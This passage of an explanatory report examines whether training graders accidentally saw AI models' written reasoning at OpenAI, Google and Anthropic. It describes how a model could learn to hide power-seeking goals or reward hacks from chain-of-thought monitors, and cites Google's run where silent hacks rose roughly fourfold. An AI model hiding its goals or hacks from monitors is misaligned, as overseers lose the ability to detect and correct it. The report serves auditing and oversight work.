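Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It judged that news of the leak alone would have raised concern about releasing the models, and that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of that added concern. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect but not a narrow one, and Redwood describes what a narrow effect might look like.

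A model could mention a goal of gaining power in its reasoning in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes. If the grader marked down the reasoning only in those episodes, the model could learn over many episodes to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The monitorability score would stay the same because nothing else about the model's reasoning would change. Comparing the graders would also show almost no difference, because they would disagree so rarely.

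The damaging episodes would be 1.5 per cent × 0.1 per cent of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives 150 in a million, which seems to be a slip.) So few episodes could still matter, because the companies' training runs are enormous and the comparison between graders wasn't very sensitive. Redwood points out that two graders that *can't* see the reasoning might plausibly disagree 3 per cent of the time because their instructions differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed another 1 per cent of the scores, the comparison could miss it.

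Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The leak could then have distorted the scores for as many as

10 trillion × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

without OpenAI's comparison detecting it. Whether that would be enough to change the reasoning is hard to say. OpenAI treats the true size of its training runs as a commercial secret, so Redwood could only guess at it. OpenAI's experiments help, but they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A model might learn to hide a rare remark about its goals much faster, or much more slowly, than it learns to sound confident.

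Redwood thinks the leak is unlikely to have taught the models to hide such things, and tentatively puts the chance at 3 per cent. Even if it did, a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals, and the same evidence could be lost for later models trained partly on its output.

How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI, because some of its statements rest on evidence it didn't share. Redwood says the post looks very reasonable if we assume the missing evidence supports it, and somewhat worse if we ignore the claims OpenAI hasn't defended. If we assume OpenAI chose what to report to persuade us, Redwood finds the post "absolutely not convincing".

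Redwood mostly used the middle standard, which seems right for models it doesn't consider very dangerous. A regulator assessing a far more capable model should move towards the last standard, and would then need to see the training records.

### A leak with a measurable effect

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for reward hacking, which means using tricks to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

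Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

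If those features rose in proportion to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, so a monitor of the reasoning could miss roughly four times as many. Someone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the penalty's input, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the change in the leaky run. However, Google chose these small runs for comparison afterwards rather than designing an experiment, and the size and speed of the effect may differ in a large model. Google didn't use the leaky run in any model it released.

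OpenAI found no clear effect and Google found a large one, but the results don't conflict. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model that openly discussed one was very likely to lose reward for it. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning, but it seems to have affected their scores little, if at all. Some of Anthropic's reward code may have ignored the reasoning completely, as a program that only compares a final number with the right answer would. In all of these cases, the grader was given the reasoning. That is enough for an assessor to judge whether the promise held, but judging how much harm was done also requires knowing how the grader used the reasoning.

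Google's stated policy is looser than the promise in the running example. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A grader that isn't a monitor could read the reasoning without breaching that policy. Google also says "avoid" rather than "never", so one accident in a small run doesn't clearly breach the policy either.

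### A clean run may not be enough

A model's reasoning may become harder to monitor as the model improves, even if the company keeps its graders from seeing that reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators of this: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predict text better before the later stages of training, and models with certain designs, solve problems better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase control. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

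New models can also inherit faults from older ones. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer might therefore protect every grader in this year's training run and still produce a model with habits from a run several years ago.

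For this reason, Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks inherited habits, and the way training on answers tends to affect reasoning too, could easily matter more than the small leaks at OpenAI. Accidental grading is still useful for an assessor to examine, because it is much easier to check than the other causes, and a company that can't control what its graders receive will probably struggle with anything subtler.

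The work also depends on people who may leave. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper warning that monitoring might be fragile, contributed to OpenAI's study but had left the company by the time it came out in November 2026. An assessor should ask who now maintains the scanner.

### Scores for public promises

The cases of accidental grading cover one property at three companies. The record on the voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 covers more companies and properties, but in less detail. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. The eight commitments covered testing products before release, securing systems and earning the public's trust.

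*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent.

A low score may mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing about it, so these percentages are not probabilities that a company will keep a promise. The ambiguity is greatest for the security of model weights, where outsiders could check very little and a company with good defences has some reason not to describe them. A regulator can therefore learn more from the study about which promises outsiders can check than about which ones companies have kept.

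The wording of the commitments makes scoring harder still. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, so a company behind its competitors could have released many new models that the commitments never covered. The September version compared each new model with the signatory's own most advanced one, so it covered far more models. The signatories of the 2026 White House accord promised "stronger controls", according to Hindustan Times, but nobody can score that promise without knowing how strong the controls were before.

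Scores based on disclosure also can't reveal a failure that the company hasn't noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had left test environments it believed were isolated connected to the open internet. Its first search for the affected test runs missed some of them.
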